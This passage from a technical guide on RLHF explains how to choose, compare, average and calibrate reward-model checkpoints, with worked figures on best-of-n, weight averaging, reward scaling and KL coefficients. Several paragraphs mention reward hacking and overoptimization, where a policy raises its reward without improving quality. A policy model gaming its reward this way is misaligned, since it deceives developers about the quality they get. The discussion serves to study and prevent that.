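A developer can check margins and reward variance without labels. The policy can generate eight responses to each of 500 prompts, and each checkpoint's rewards, divided by its temperature, show how far apart it scores the responses to each prompt. Nearly equal rewards on many prompts suggest that training with PPO will be slow. With GRPO, a single response scored far above the others is a greater concern. The developer should also read the highest-scoring responses for faults such as unnecessary length or lists. Because the evidence on reward variance is mixed, the developer should use this step to find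 problems rather than to rank the checkpoints.

Best-of-n sampling then tests how each checkpoint handles the responses it scores highest. All the checkpoints can score the same set of N responses per prompt. If a checkpoint ranks them from 1 (lowest) to N, the probability that response i is the best of n drawn at random is

(i − 1 choose n − 1) / (N choose n).

With judge scores for all N responses, this gives the expected quality for every n up to N without further sampling. If the expected quality falls as n rises, the checkpoint is probably scoring some bad responses too highly. For 300 prompts and N = 64, the judge has to score 19,200 responses.

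Comparing only the responses that two checkpoints select at n = 64 takes less work, since identical choices need no judgement. If the checkpoints choose differently on 250 prompts, the win rate has a standard error of 3.2 points, so one checkpoint must win about 56% of the comparisons to have a clear lead. The judge should be more accurate than the checkpoints and trained on different data. Otherwise it may reward the same errors, or be too noisy to tell the checkpoints apart, as may have happened in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

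Short reinforcement learning runs are the closest test of what the developer wants to know. Stiennon and colleagues used 320 GPU-days per policy, so three runs of a tenth of the full length would take about 96 GPU-days. The developer should compare the policies after the same number of updates and at the same KL divergence, because a checkpoint that gives larger rewards may just move the policy faster. People or the independent judge should decide which policy is better. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a policy can look strong on its training reward and still do badly on later tests.

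The main risk of a short run is that it ends before overoptimization begins. Gao and colleagues' reward models differed mainly in the later stages of PPO, and in one of Ono and colleagues' runs, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 before it fell. A developer could weaken the KL penalty in the short runs to reach the planned KL divergence in fewer updates. Gao and colleagues' results make this plausible, but nobody has tested it for choosing checkpoints.

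If the last two or three checkpoints still look equally good, the choice between them probably matters little, and the last checkpoint of the first epoch is a reasonable default.

### Averaging instead of choosing

A developer can also combine reward models by averaging their weights. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) do this in *WARM* with several reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with different settings. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals, whereas an ensemble must run every member. In their summarization experiments, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model.

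Averaging the weights of neural networks can fail, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. According to Google DeepMind's slides on the method, models fine-tuned from a shared starting point usually stay close enough for the average to work. The averaged model's reward is then roughly the average of the individual rewards.

How much this helps depends on how many errors the reward models share. If M reward models have errors of equal variance v, with a correlation of c between any two, their average has an error variance of

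v × (c + (1 − c)/M).

Averaging six models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the error variance by 42%. In the model of random errors described earlier, that would raise accuracy from 70% to about 74%. With a correlation of 0.9, which may be more realistic for late checkpoints of one run, the error variance falls by only 8% and accuracy rises to about 71%. These correlations are illustrative, but averaging separate runs should probably help more than averaging neighbouring checkpoints.

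*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) uses weight averaging as a baseline, with six reward models, as Ramé and colleagues recommend. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that averaging did not stop a bias in the preference data from growing during optimization. A developer with several saved checkpoints can still average their weights and test the result in the same way as the other candidates.

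### When raw calibration matters

In uses that depend on the size of the rewards as well as their order, a checkpoint with badly scaled margins can cause mistakes even if it ranks responses well.

One such use is combining several reward models. Suppose one response gets 2 for helpfulness and −0.5 for safety, while another gets 0.5 for both. The totals are 1.5 and 1, so the less safe response ranks higher. If the safety model's rewards were three times as large, the totals would be 0.5 and 2, and the safer response would rank higher. The scale of each reward model therefore acts as a weight that the developer may not have intended. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) identifies differences in the range of rewards as one cause of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without improving quality.

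Temperature scaling puts each reward in units of log-odds, but the developer still has to decide how to combine the rewards. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes subtracting a reference value from each reward, applying the logistic function, and adding the logarithms of the results. If the reference values are zero, this ranks responses by the product of their probabilities, which are 0.88 and 0.38 for the first response and 0.62 and 0.62 for the second. The products are 0.33 and 0.39, so the second response, which does reasonably well on both qualities, ranks higher. Because the method treats the transformed rewards as probabilities, it works as intended only if they are calibrated.

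Fixed probability thresholds also require calibration. A developer might use a reward model to label new pairs and keep only those with a predicted probability above 90%, expecting at most 10% of the labels to be wrong. Checkpoint B from the earlier example gives its preferred response a probability of 99% on every pair but is right on only 80% of them. The developer would keep every pair, and 20% of the labels would be wrong. After temperature scaling, the predicted probabilities would fall to 80%, and the developer would keep none.

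The same problem affects abstention, where uncertain cases go to people instead of the reward model. If a human label costs a fifth as much as a mistake, asking a person is worthwhile whenever the probability of a mistake exceeds 20%. An overconfident checkpoint underestimates this probability, so too few cases would go to people. Probabilities near the threshold matter most, so a developer should check calibration there as well as on average.

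Calibration also matters when a developer tunes the KL coefficient β with one checkpoint and reuses it with another whose margins have a different scale. The developer can divide each checkpoint's rewards by its temperature, or leave the rewards unchanged and set

new β = old β × (new temperature / old temperature).

The two checkpoints in the previous example, with margins of 0.85 and 2, have temperatures of 1 and about 2.1, so a β of 0.05 for the earlier checkpoint becomes about 0.11 for the later one. This adjustment assumes that one temperature fitted on held-out pairs suits every kind of prompt and the policy's own responses.
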